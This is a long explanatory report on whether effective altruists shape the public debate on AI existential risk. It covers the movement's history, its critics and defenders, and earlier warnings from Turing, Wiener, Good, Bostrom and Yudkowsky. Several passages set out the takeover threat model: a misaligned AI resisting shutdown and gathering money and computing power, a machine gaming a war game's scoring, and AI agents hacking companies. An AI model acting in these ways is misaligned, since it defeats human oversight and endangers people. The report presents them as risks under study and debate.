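# Do Effective Altruists Shape the Public Debate on AI Existential Risk?

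## What are effective altruism and the AI existential-risk debate?

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that took its name in 2011, uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do the most good. One cause its members have adopted is existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the chance that advanced AI systems kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future. Governments, newspapers and AI companies now publicly debate this risk, and critics from left-wing academics to the Trump administration say that effective altruists have set the terms of the debate. How accurate this claim is depends partly on who counts as an effective altruist and what it means to shape a debate.

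### The founding idea

Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can in 2009, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities (Forlini, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* defines effective altruism as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then acting on the answer.

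The most important words are "as much as possible". *Our Top Charities*, published by GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, puts the price of an insecticide-treated malaria net at about $6 and the cost of saving a life with such nets at about $5,500. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million when assessing safety measures. That sum could prevent about 2,600 deaths through malaria nets. This comparison overstates the nets' advantage a little, since $14.2 million is the most the department thinks worth paying to prevent one death, and many safety measures cost less. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, uses a lower figure of $1 million per life in rich countries and gets a ratio of about 180. Even at that ratio, a donor's choice of charity can easily matter more than the size of the gift.

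### From malaria nets to AI

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Longtermists extend the reasoning about nets from distance to time, arguing that if a child's life counts equally in Guinea and in Ohio, it also counts equally in this century and in a later one. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who funded longtermist projects until his company collapsed in 2022, said in an interview quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, "There are trillions of people who have not yet been born." Some present choices might decide whether those people ever live.

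Suppose, for illustration, that 8 trillion people are still to be born if humanity survives. Cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would then save, on average, 8 billion future lives. That is roughly the number of people now alive, and more than any malaria programme could save.

Readers can reject this argument at several points. Some philosophers deny that anyone is wronged by never coming into existence. Others doubt that anyone can estimate a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the probability of extinction, and when that estimate is multiplied by trillions, a small error in it outweighs everything else in the calculation.

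The number of future people does not by itself lead to a focus on AI either. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told MIT Technology Review that legal and economic scholars were working on duties to future generations from the 1960s to the 1980s, and their concern was the environment and fairness between generations. Two further preferences lead effective altruists to AI. The first is for preventing losses that are total and permanent. MacAskill treats climate change as an existential threat only in an extreme form that ends agriculture, whereas a hostile or uncontrolled AI could, on this view, end humanity outright. The second is for working on neglected problems. *Effective altruism in depth* counts a few thousand researchers working to keep AI in line with human values, against hundreds of thousands or even millions making it more powerful.

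Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, finds effective altruism's turn to AI existential risk "very strange". It looks to her like an excuse to think about science fiction while people starve.

One can worry about AI existential risk without accepting longtermism. If people could lose control of AI within a few decades, many of the victims would be people alive today, and ordinary concern for them is reason enough to act. Many effective altruists never made longtermism their main concern. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes the effective altruists it surveyed as seemingly lukewarm about longtermism, based on their answers about the movement's shift towards longtermist causes. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own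 story* (2026) that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that global health has for many years received much more money.

### What the worry is

The leading AI companies aim to build systems that match or surpass people at every task. Engineers train these systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet reliably check what aims a system has picked up in training. Kaste, in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, reports the view that the methods behind ChatGPT have made it harder to align an AI with human interests. A system whose aims were somewhat off would have reason to stop people from switching it off and to gather money and computing power, because those things help with almost any aim. If it were also more capable than its overseers, it might succeed. The argument does not assume that the system is malicious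 or conscious. The feared outcome is either human extinction or a world in which people have as little control over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs. People who worry about this disagree widely about how likely it is and how soon it could happen.

### Neighbouring groups

Newspapers often conflate four groups. One is the rationalist community, the network around the forum LessWrong. It is older than EA and overlaps with it, but its members share an interest in thinking clearly and avoiding cognitive biases, which doesn't commit them to giving money away. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, describes LessWrong in the 2010s as the place to take artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously before the mainstream did. AGI means AI with human-level ability in every area.

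AI safety is a field people can work in without holding any view on charity. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, the term once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, but now covers research on AI that might seek power and harm people to avoid being shut down. Many who do that research have ties to EA.

AI ethics is research on the harms of AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. Gebru belongs to this field, not to EA or the rationalist community. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and argues that its main disagreement with AI safety is over how likely uncontrollable AI is. Safety researchers generally expect continued progress to eventually produce autonomous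 systems that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Many of their other disputes, including those over money and good faith, follow from this disagreement.

The two camps still want many of the same regulations, and some organizations belong to neither. AlgorithmWatch, which focuses on AI's present problems, says it takes long-term risks seriously and objects only when attention to AGI displaces all other concerns. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, likewise describes a range of competing voices rather than two sides.

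### Who counts as an insider

This report counts someone as an EA insider if they call themselves an effective altruist, have worked for or trained with an EA organization, or take money from an EA-linked donor. Agreeing with effective altruists about AI does not make someone an insider. If it did, the claim that insiders dominate the worry about AI would be true by definition.

Robinson is clearly an insider, since he runs an organisation in the movement, while Gebru is an outsider who criticises it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies pandemic policy, is an insider only through its funding. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, became the centre's largest funder in 2016. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of this grantmaker.

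The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is a less clear case. *Effective altruism in depth* lists it among the movement's achievements and credits its founding to the AI researcher Stuart Russell "and others inspired by effective altruism", which may or may not mean that Russell was inspired by it too. People in a movement may want to claim prominent supporters, so their account of whom it inspired is weaker evidence that someone is an insider than a grant or a job would be.

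eNCA describes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as a key figure in EA's early days who now keeps his distance from it. A past role in the movement is one of the three ties, but it should include a date so that readers don't mistake a connection from 2012 for a current allegiance. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of EA who also works there, but marriage is not one of the three ties.

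The hardest person to classify is a researcher who accepts an EA-linked grant but rejects the philosophy. Kemp comes close. He is a longtermist by some definitions, and he works at a centre co-founded by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who donates to AI-risk research. But he and his colleague Carla Zoe Cremer wrote a paper attacking the field's narrow "techno-utopian approach", and he told MIT Technology Review that a few funders with a particular ideology select the ideas they like. Anyone in such a position who takes the funders' money is an insider under the definition, because money can influence what dissenters study as well as what believers study. It would be a mistake, though, to count the dissenter as a voice for EA. A tally of everyone with a grant will always be well above a tally of people who hold the movement's views, so a critic who treats the first as a measure of the second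 has a much weaker case than it seems.

### How many there are, and who they are

The movement is small. *CEA is growing again* (Li, 2026) reports that 58,000 people had some contact with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025, including anyone who viewed three pages of its website. About 10,000 of them engaged more than once or twice, 4,900 were starting to act on EA principles in a substantial way, and roughly 2,700 held jobs the centre considers high-impact. Each group includes the smaller ones after it. The count excludes anyone who gives to a recommended charity but never uses the centre's programmes.

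An older estimate that used a different method was similar. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* had 926 highly engaged respondents. Checks against forum accounts and local groups suggested that the survey reached about 40% of such people, which implies a total of about 2,315, or around 6,500 active members including the moderately engaged. If a group of this size shapes a worldwide debate, it does so through money and well-placed jobs, because it has too few members to do so otherwise.

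In the 2024 edition of the survey, which Forlini cites, the movement was 68.8% male, 75% white and 70% left-leaning, with an average age of 32.4. MIT Technology Review's figures for 2020 were nearly the same, at 71% male and 76% white.

These percentages describe the people who chose to answer, 2,078 of them in 2024. The organisers post an open invitation, *Please take the EA Survey 2024*, because nobody has a list of effective altruists from which to draw a random sample. Rethink Priorities expects committed members to see the invitation more often and to care more about responding, so the results represent the core of the movement better than its casual donors. Senior figures may also be underrepresented, because some worry that readers could identify them from their answers. This makes the survey a weak guide to senior figures, and the charge about AI is largely about them.

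### What "shaping" can mean

Influence over a debate comes in several forms, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

Agenda setting is influence over which issues people think about. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures and wide press coverage. Other researchers protested that it put speculative risks ahead of harms the industry was already causing, an objection largely about which issues should get attention. The natural evidence for agenda setting is the amount of press coverage each issue gets over time.

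Framing is influence over how people describe an issue, including what they treat as its cause and remedy. Bristow and colleagues give the example of the word "misalignment". Calling a biased hiring program misaligned makes the bias sound like a technical fault that needs a technical repair, while an applicant the program rejected might call it discrimination. Similarly, if people use "safety" only for extinction risks, biased police software no longer counts as a safety issue.

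Gatekeeping is control over who gets a grant, a job or a platform. Kemp complains of this when he says researchers must speak the funders' language to advance and win more money. This form of influence is the hardest for outsiders to check because rejected applications rarely become public.

Drafting policy means writing the text of laws, standards and official advice, or placing the people who write it. This leaves a record in documents and staff lists. A group could be strong in one form of influence and weak in another. It might win wide press coverage for AI without getting any text into law, or write part of a law while remaining unknown to the public.

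### The counterfactual test

To judge whether effective altruists changed the debate, one has to ask what it would look like if the movement had never existed, because their participation alone does not show that they influenced it.

Effective altruists ask the same question about their own charities. GiveWell (2021) estimated what $4,500 achieved in a distribution of mosquito nets in Guinea. The money bought 1,001 nets. About 795 were used, and they covered 1,431 people, of whom 12 would ordinarily die each year from any cause. The nets cut that to about 11.4 deaths a year and lasted 2.1 years on average, which comes to 1.3 lives saved. GiveWell then lowered this figure by nearly a quarter, to 1.0, because it expected other funders to respond by moving some of their own money out of nets.

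Claims that effective altruism (EA) shaped the AI debate usually don't address what would have happened without it. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP interviewed at an EA conference in 2026, said that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". Brandes meant this as praise, but a critic could make the same claim as an accusation. The claim may be wrong in both cases, because machines that converse and write software might have alarmed people regardless of who had written about them beforehand.

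We can't observe how the debate would have gone without effective altruists, so the evidence has to be indirect. It includes whether anyone raised the worry before the movement existed and whether people with no tie to it reach the same view now. Timing also matters. If attention rose when new AI products were released, there is less reason to credit the movement than if attention rose with its grants. The answer could also depend on the form of influence. Without the movement, the subject might still have come up, but ten years later, or under a different name and with different proposed remedies.

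## Who says that insiders shape the debate, and what do they claim?

Academics and journalists had been accusing effective altruists of steering the AI debate for years before the US government made the same accusation in September 2026. The accusers agree on little else. Some think AI is harmless, others think it may kill everyone, and they hope to achieve different things by making the accusation.

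### The Trump administration and its allies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, set out the administration's version of the claim in November 2025. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups funded by EA billionaires. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations that want strict AI rules or a halt to development. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, and says these donors have put more than $1 billion into work on AI existential risk.

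Sacks cited a poll as evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked. In it, 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with only 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in far more than the presence of EA donors. Comparing American opinion before and after the grants would be a better test. Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy has funded technical research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the $1 billion isn't a publicity budget.

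Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a prominent newsletter about EA, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses rather than extinction. If so, the donors paid to spread a fear that most of the public doesn't share. This reply is less convincing now that a 2026 Politico poll, cited by Forlini, has found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

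The campaign against EA by name began in mid-September 2026, after AI agents had hacked several outside companies and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over and said, "The whole thing is a hoax." The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) reports that on 16 September an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist, captioned that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) says the administration is casting effective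 altruists as the enemy.

Officials made the same case in interviews and speeches. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that calls for AI safety come from a "deep-rooted" ideology, which he called "pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Forlini quotes, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

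A memo then began circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author is a Trump political adviser who doesn't work there. The adviser wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo names Dario Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network and lists his family connections under the label "The Anthropic knot".

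Like Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had called for a slowdown, and none of these three is a leading figure in EA. Curi and Caputo's sources say that, with midterm elections approaching, Trump's surrogates see Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Their choice of target is therefore weak evidence of who started the calls to slow down.

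The administration wants to prevent regulation. Its officials argue that the safety agenda would let China overtake the United States, and Forlini adds that they fear a slowdown would sink a stock market that AI shares have lifted. She says opponents of regulation attack EA to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026). He compares its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small group claiming special insight into the future and the right to make others comply. He warns readers that they will lose access to the century's most important technology. *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Sankar has gone further and accused the movement of an "attempted coup". Conservative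 attacks on the movement continued in December with *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026).

### Critics on the left

Left-wing critics have made this claim for longer, and they usually dislike the administration as much as they dislike EA. Gebru, a computer scientist, wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that EA's ideology was driving the AI research agenda, and that the result was a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

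In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, the philosopher Émile Torres recalls having been a "true believer" in longtermism who spoke at its institutes and published dozens of articles defending it. By the end of 2019, Torres had decided that people could use the philosophy to justify extreme acts. Torres and Gebru later coined the label TESCREAL for a bundle of seven overlapping ideologies that includes EA and longtermism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these ideas as holding all of them, even though many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to transcend human biology.

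In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls EA a "dangerous cult" and Anthropic "basically an EA organization", and warns that the company's stock market listing will send billions of dollars to the movement. Torres spends much of the essay accusing the movement of hypocrisy. MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried to get rich so that he could give the money away, and vouched for his modest habits while Bankman-Fried was living in a $35 million penthouse. The parent organization of the Centre for Effective Altruism bought a mansion near Oxford for $18.5 million.

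Most of these serious complaints about the movement's leaders have no bearing on whether it shaped the AI debate, but one detail does. Torres says, citing a whistleblower at a public relations firm, that MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote *What We Owe the Future*, his book on longtermism. If that's right, the book had more money behind it than most advocacy groups could spend on publicity.

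Other left-wing writers care more about wealth and power than about AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) thinks the movement's excesses are far worse than the AI doomerism Trump complains about.

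In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) objects that people in mainstream debate now treat it as settled fact that AI is the most transformative technology of all time. She says the idea grew out of cult-like beliefs at the edge of the tech industry. Her main example is the pitch that Musk's SpaceX made to investors. This broader criticism applies to people who sell AI as well as people who fear it, and many of them have no tie to EA.

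Faine Greenwood, who writes about drones, makes the most vivid complaint about experts. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) asks readers to imagine that the United States had never paid aviation engineers to study drones hitting passenger jets, and had instead paid recent graduates and bloggers to study superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people. The analogy holds only if losing control of AI is about as likely as dogs growing thumbs, which is the point in dispute. But it is still fair to ask who gets the money and the title of safety researcher, and scholars of AI ethics and of science ask this more soberly.

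### Critics who fear AI catastrophe

Other critics share the movement's fear of AI but don't trust the movement to deal with it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes their most detailed argument in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever or whatever experiences it.

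If AI systems could feel pleasure, and a data centre could produce ten times as much of it from a unit of electricity as human lives can, a total utilitarian would have reason to give the data centre all the electricity. Hendrycks points to a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who consider a compromise in which such digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest. He doesn't think that utilitarians at AI companies are planning extinction, but he worries that if voters decided to keep humans in charge forever, some utilitarians who believed that AI systems would govern better might release the systems anyway and accept a risk of extinction.

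Hendrycks calls this an "insider threat". He says that people with roots in EA hold leading alignment posts at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that they have preferred to hire fellow utilitarians. Once AI can do most AI research, companies will depend less on these employees, and he thinks the US government should then consider blocking their influence.

The philosophical half of this argument is stronger than the half about people. Hendrycks cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and they don't measure how many of those professionals are effective altruists. They also imply that at least 85% of the profession holds neither view. Several of the ties Hendrycks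 lists are marriages or shared houses, which show that people know each other but don't show what they believe.

*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on the EA Forum, called the essay well informed and urged effective altruists to have an answer ready. One commenter under that post complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes where it leads, and pointed out that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. Another attacked his alternative, which weights care for others by how closely connected they are to oneself, arguing that men who feel closer to other men could use it to defend sexism.

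In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the companies building AI, and too willing to let AI systems inherit the future. Unlike Sacks, who wants the safety campaign to fail, Williams wants it to succeed, led by "humanists" instead of effective altruists.

### Strangling the industry or serving it

These critics contradict one another about what EA has done to the AI industry. Sacks and Sankar say that effective altruists are trying to strangle it. Gebru says they drive its race forward, and an essay in Salon (2024) makes the same case. On this account, people who feared artificial general intelligence made it exciting through their books and conferences, then went to work for the companies building it, and so sped up its development more than its enthusiasts did. EA funding offers some support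 for this, since Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

Both accounts could be partly true. A movement can help start an industry and later lobby to restrain it, and its members can do both at the same time without coordinating. But the critics can't all be right about the overall effect. Sacks is wrong to say that effective altruists are handicapping the country if they have sped AI up on balance, and the Salon essay is wrong if they have slowed it down. None of these critics has estimated the net effect.

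It's also too easy to treat anything effective altruists do as a sign of their power. If joining an AI company counts as evidence that the movement controls the industry, and campaigning against AI companies counts as evidence that it controls the opposition, then nothing its members do could count as evidence against its control.

The critics all believe that the movement is powerful. Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has had friends in the rationalist community for nearly 20 years, writes in *EA Safety* (2026) that he used to find the movement ignorable but that it is now too big and consequential to ignore. Some insiders agree that it is powerful. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, says in the AFP report carried by eNCA that the movement is "actually really influencing the world".

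This agreement is weak evidence. Many of the critics repeat the same few facts, such as Bankman-Fried's donations and the Amodei family's connections, so their claims aren't independent. Both the critics and the movement also have reasons to exaggerate its influence. Politicians benefit from having someone to blame, and a movement that asks people for their money and careers benefits from looking influential.

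### The movement's replies

Robinson, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that it would be false to say that EA is AI safety, since global health receives more money. The funding point is a good answer to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, whose headline charge is that the movement went from global poverty to AI doomerism. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the movement shapes the AI debate, because a movement could spend most of its money on malaria nets and still dominate a field as small as AI safety was ten years ago.

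Some insiders want effective altruism (EA) to focus more on AI. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, based on a memo for a meeting of the movement's organisers, argues that EA should take on the mission of making the transition to a world with AGI go well. That would include work on neglected topics such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of human power.

Another common reply is that EA has no leader and no single view. Adelstein told Roytburg, in response to Weiss-Blatt's map, that hundreds of groups can use similar language without coordinating. That's true, and the map alone doesn't prove the plot Sacks describes. But groups can also become alike without anyone giving orders, because they apply to the same few funders.

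Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who has attended EA conferences since 2017, says outsiders judge the movement by its loudest members. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), she describes a wing of AI safety that puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 50%, and says most people in the field don't share this view. Many of the people she knows in the field work on computer chips, cybersecurity or export controls, and would rather not have the label "AI safety". She suspects that some of the loudest voices privately think the risk is smaller and project certainty to spur action.

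Olvera bases her claim on people she knows, so she can't show how large the quiet majority is. Even if she's right about its size, a loud minority might still shape public debate. More importantly, she observes that AI safety now has its own recruitment programmes, and that many newcomers join because they care about AI, not because of EA. She thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement.

In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Peter Singer (2026), a philosopher who helped to launch EA, defends the movement's record. He says that its donors have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives, and that most people who know its principles support it. Both claims could be true even if EA dominates the AI debate. Singer also quotes *The Economist* calling EA "this century's biggest idea", which does not suggest that its influence is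 small.

Anthropic's leaders deny that they belong to the effective altruism (EA) movement. Curi and Caputo report that Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member. His sister Daniela said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, said that EA is "not a theme of the organization". But Torres counts Dario among the very first effective altruists, and Scribner cites *Time* magazine, which found that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to EA.

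A denial of this kind proves little, because dropping the label has become common. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's own forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now call themselves only people working on AI safety. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* attributes some earlier departures to scandals such as Bankman-Fried's and argues that the ideas survived them. But if critics treat every denial as concealment, nobody could ever count as having left. Dated records of jobs and grants are better evidence of a person's ties to the movement than what they call themselves.

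### Four claims inside the charge

The charge that insiders shape the debate combines four claims, and evidence for one of them often does nothing for the others.

The claim about origin is that effective altruists built the field that studies AI existential risk, and that without them it would not exist in anything like its present form. This would be hard to defend if prominent scientists had argued well before 2011 that AI poses an existential risk, or if other funders had been ready to pay for the research. It would gain support if the field's first institutes and jobs depended on EA money that nobody else was offering. A weaker version of the claim is that the movement only brought the debate forward by some years.

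The claim about direction is that insiders still decide which risks people discuss, what words they use and which remedies they consider. Money and jobs are evidence that insiders have the means to do this, but not that they succeed. The most informative cases are those where insiders and others wanted different things. The claim would look strong if laws and headlines usually matched what insiders wanted, and weak if press attention rose and fell with new AI products or if people with no ties to insiders wrote the main laws. Olvera's account of a separate movement is evidence against this claim, but not against the claim about origin.

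The exclusion claim is that insiders keep other experts out. Establishing this would take evidence that qualified people sought grants, posts or seats on advisory bodies and were turned down because of their views. The absence of other experts isn't enough, because some researchers think the subject is silly and stay away by choice. The claim is false if critics of EA get these grants and positions about as often as equally qualified supporters do. A rough test would be to compare AI ethics researchers' share of advisory seats and press quotations with their share of the people who study AI's effects.

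The last claim, the discredit claim, is that the worry is unfounded because of who promoted it. Sacks relies on it when he attributes public fear to donors' money. Adelstein replies that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". The claim would have some force if people believed in the risk mostly because they trusted insiders, but not if researchers with no ties to the movement examined the arguments and came to share the worry. Hendrycks thinks effective altruists hold the top alignment jobs at the leading companies, yet he also fears extinction from AI.

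## Did the worry about AI begin with effective altruism?

In a talk he wrote for BBC radio, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, warned that machines might take over. Turing (1951) argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

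According to *What's effective altruism?* (Bauer, 2023), a group that included MacAskill and Ord coined the name "effective altruism" sixty years later, in 2011. The movement therefore didn't invent the worry. It may still have done more than anyone else to turn the worry into a field with institutes, salaries and recruits, but that part of the origin claim is harder to test.

### Warnings before the movement

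Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, gave a reason that Turing hadn't for why machines in control would do things people disliked. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing a war game. If the game's scoring differs from what the country wants, the machine may secure a "nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about, even its own survival. Wiener compared this problem, which researchers now call alignment, to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it.

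I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of a runaway process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that beat every human at intellectual work would design better machines than any human could, and those machines would design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine, he wrote, would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

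Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wider readership with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three might copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up some lines of research.

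AI researchers knew of the worry too. In the 2003 edition of the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig listed the end of the human race among the possible results of AI's success. That was eight years before effective altruism had a name, which suggests that Russell's concern did not begin with the movement, although it counts his Berkeley centre among its achievements. His colleagues mostly weren't persuaded. In 2009 a panel convened by the main American association of AI researchers reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control.

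An early warning also did not necessarily influence anyone who came later. In the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a user reports being "struck by the strong overlap" between Wiener's article and the forum's discussions. This reaction suggests that the forum did not get its ideas from Wiener.

### From a warning to a moral priority

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. It first aimed to build a superintelligent machine, not to prevent one. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes a 2002 appeal to donors: "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" The institute argued that a superintelligence could solve cancer, hunger and poverty directly, so paying for one would help more people per dollar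 than paying for aid. The claim that AI is the best use of a charitable dollar is thus at least nine years older than the name "effective altruism", and it began as a reason to speed AI up.

Yudkowsky soon came to think that a superintelligence would be deadly unless its makers got its goals right. In a 2008 chapter, he explained why it could kill people without malice: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

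Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, supplied the moral argument behind the worry. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A year later, in *Astronomical Waste*, he estimated that each second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses more than 10²⁹ possible human lives. He concluded that utilitarians should still put safety far ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future in question lasts 1 billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, so cutting the risk of losing all of it by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 10 million years.

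Effective altruists inherited this calculation along with its weak points. The example of 8 trillion future people is the same argument with smaller numbers.

The argument then moved to online forums. On Overcoming Bias, which opened in 2006, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's essays there became the core of LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Felicifia, a smaller forum for utilitarians, matters more to the history of effective altruism because people who wanted to rank charities and people who wanted to prevent extinction both read it before either group had a movement. Jason Matheny, who later introduced Ord to the statistics used to compare health charities, argued there in 2006 that preventing extinction was the cheapest way to save lives. Ord announced Giving What We Can on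 the same forum in 2007, two years before its formal launch.

The field's first institutes did not depend on EA funding, which was one of the tests for the origin claim. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel was a leading donor to the Singularity Institute, and a gift from the computer entrepreneur James Martin helped Bostrom open the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

### What effective altruists added

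The movement brought a method for comparing this cause with others. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill and Benjamin Todd launched in 2011, came to score problems by multiplying three quantities:

- how much good it would do to solve 1% of the problem
- what percentage of the problem a 1% increase in resources would solve
- what percentage increase in resources one more person or dollar represents

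The percentages cancel, which leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. The third quantity, neglect, favours small fields. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10% on a problem that gets $10 million a year, but by only 0.01% on one that gets $10 billion. Hardly anyone worked on AI risk in 2011, so it scored very well on neglect. The weakness is in the other two quantities, which researchers can estimate from trials for malaria nets but have to guess for AI.

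The movement also had followers who had already promised to act on such rankings. The Singularity Institute could tell donors that it was the best cause in the world, but 80,000 Hours could advise graduates on which degree to take and which jobs to apply for. 80,000 Hours has put AI at or near the top of its list of problems since 2016.

Some of effective altruism's founders already knew about existential risk when the movement began. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, traces the overlap between people in the movement and people working on existential risk. Ord recalls that Bostrom probably told him about existential risk on the day they met in 2003. They were writing together by 2004, and Ord was working at Bostrom's institute when he thought of Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped design its first logo. Nick Beckstead, who co-founded the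 first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010, won an essay prize from Bostrom's institute the next year for a piece on existential risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism lists as its head of events a former chief operating officer of MIRI who had also produced MIRI's conference, the Singularity Summit.

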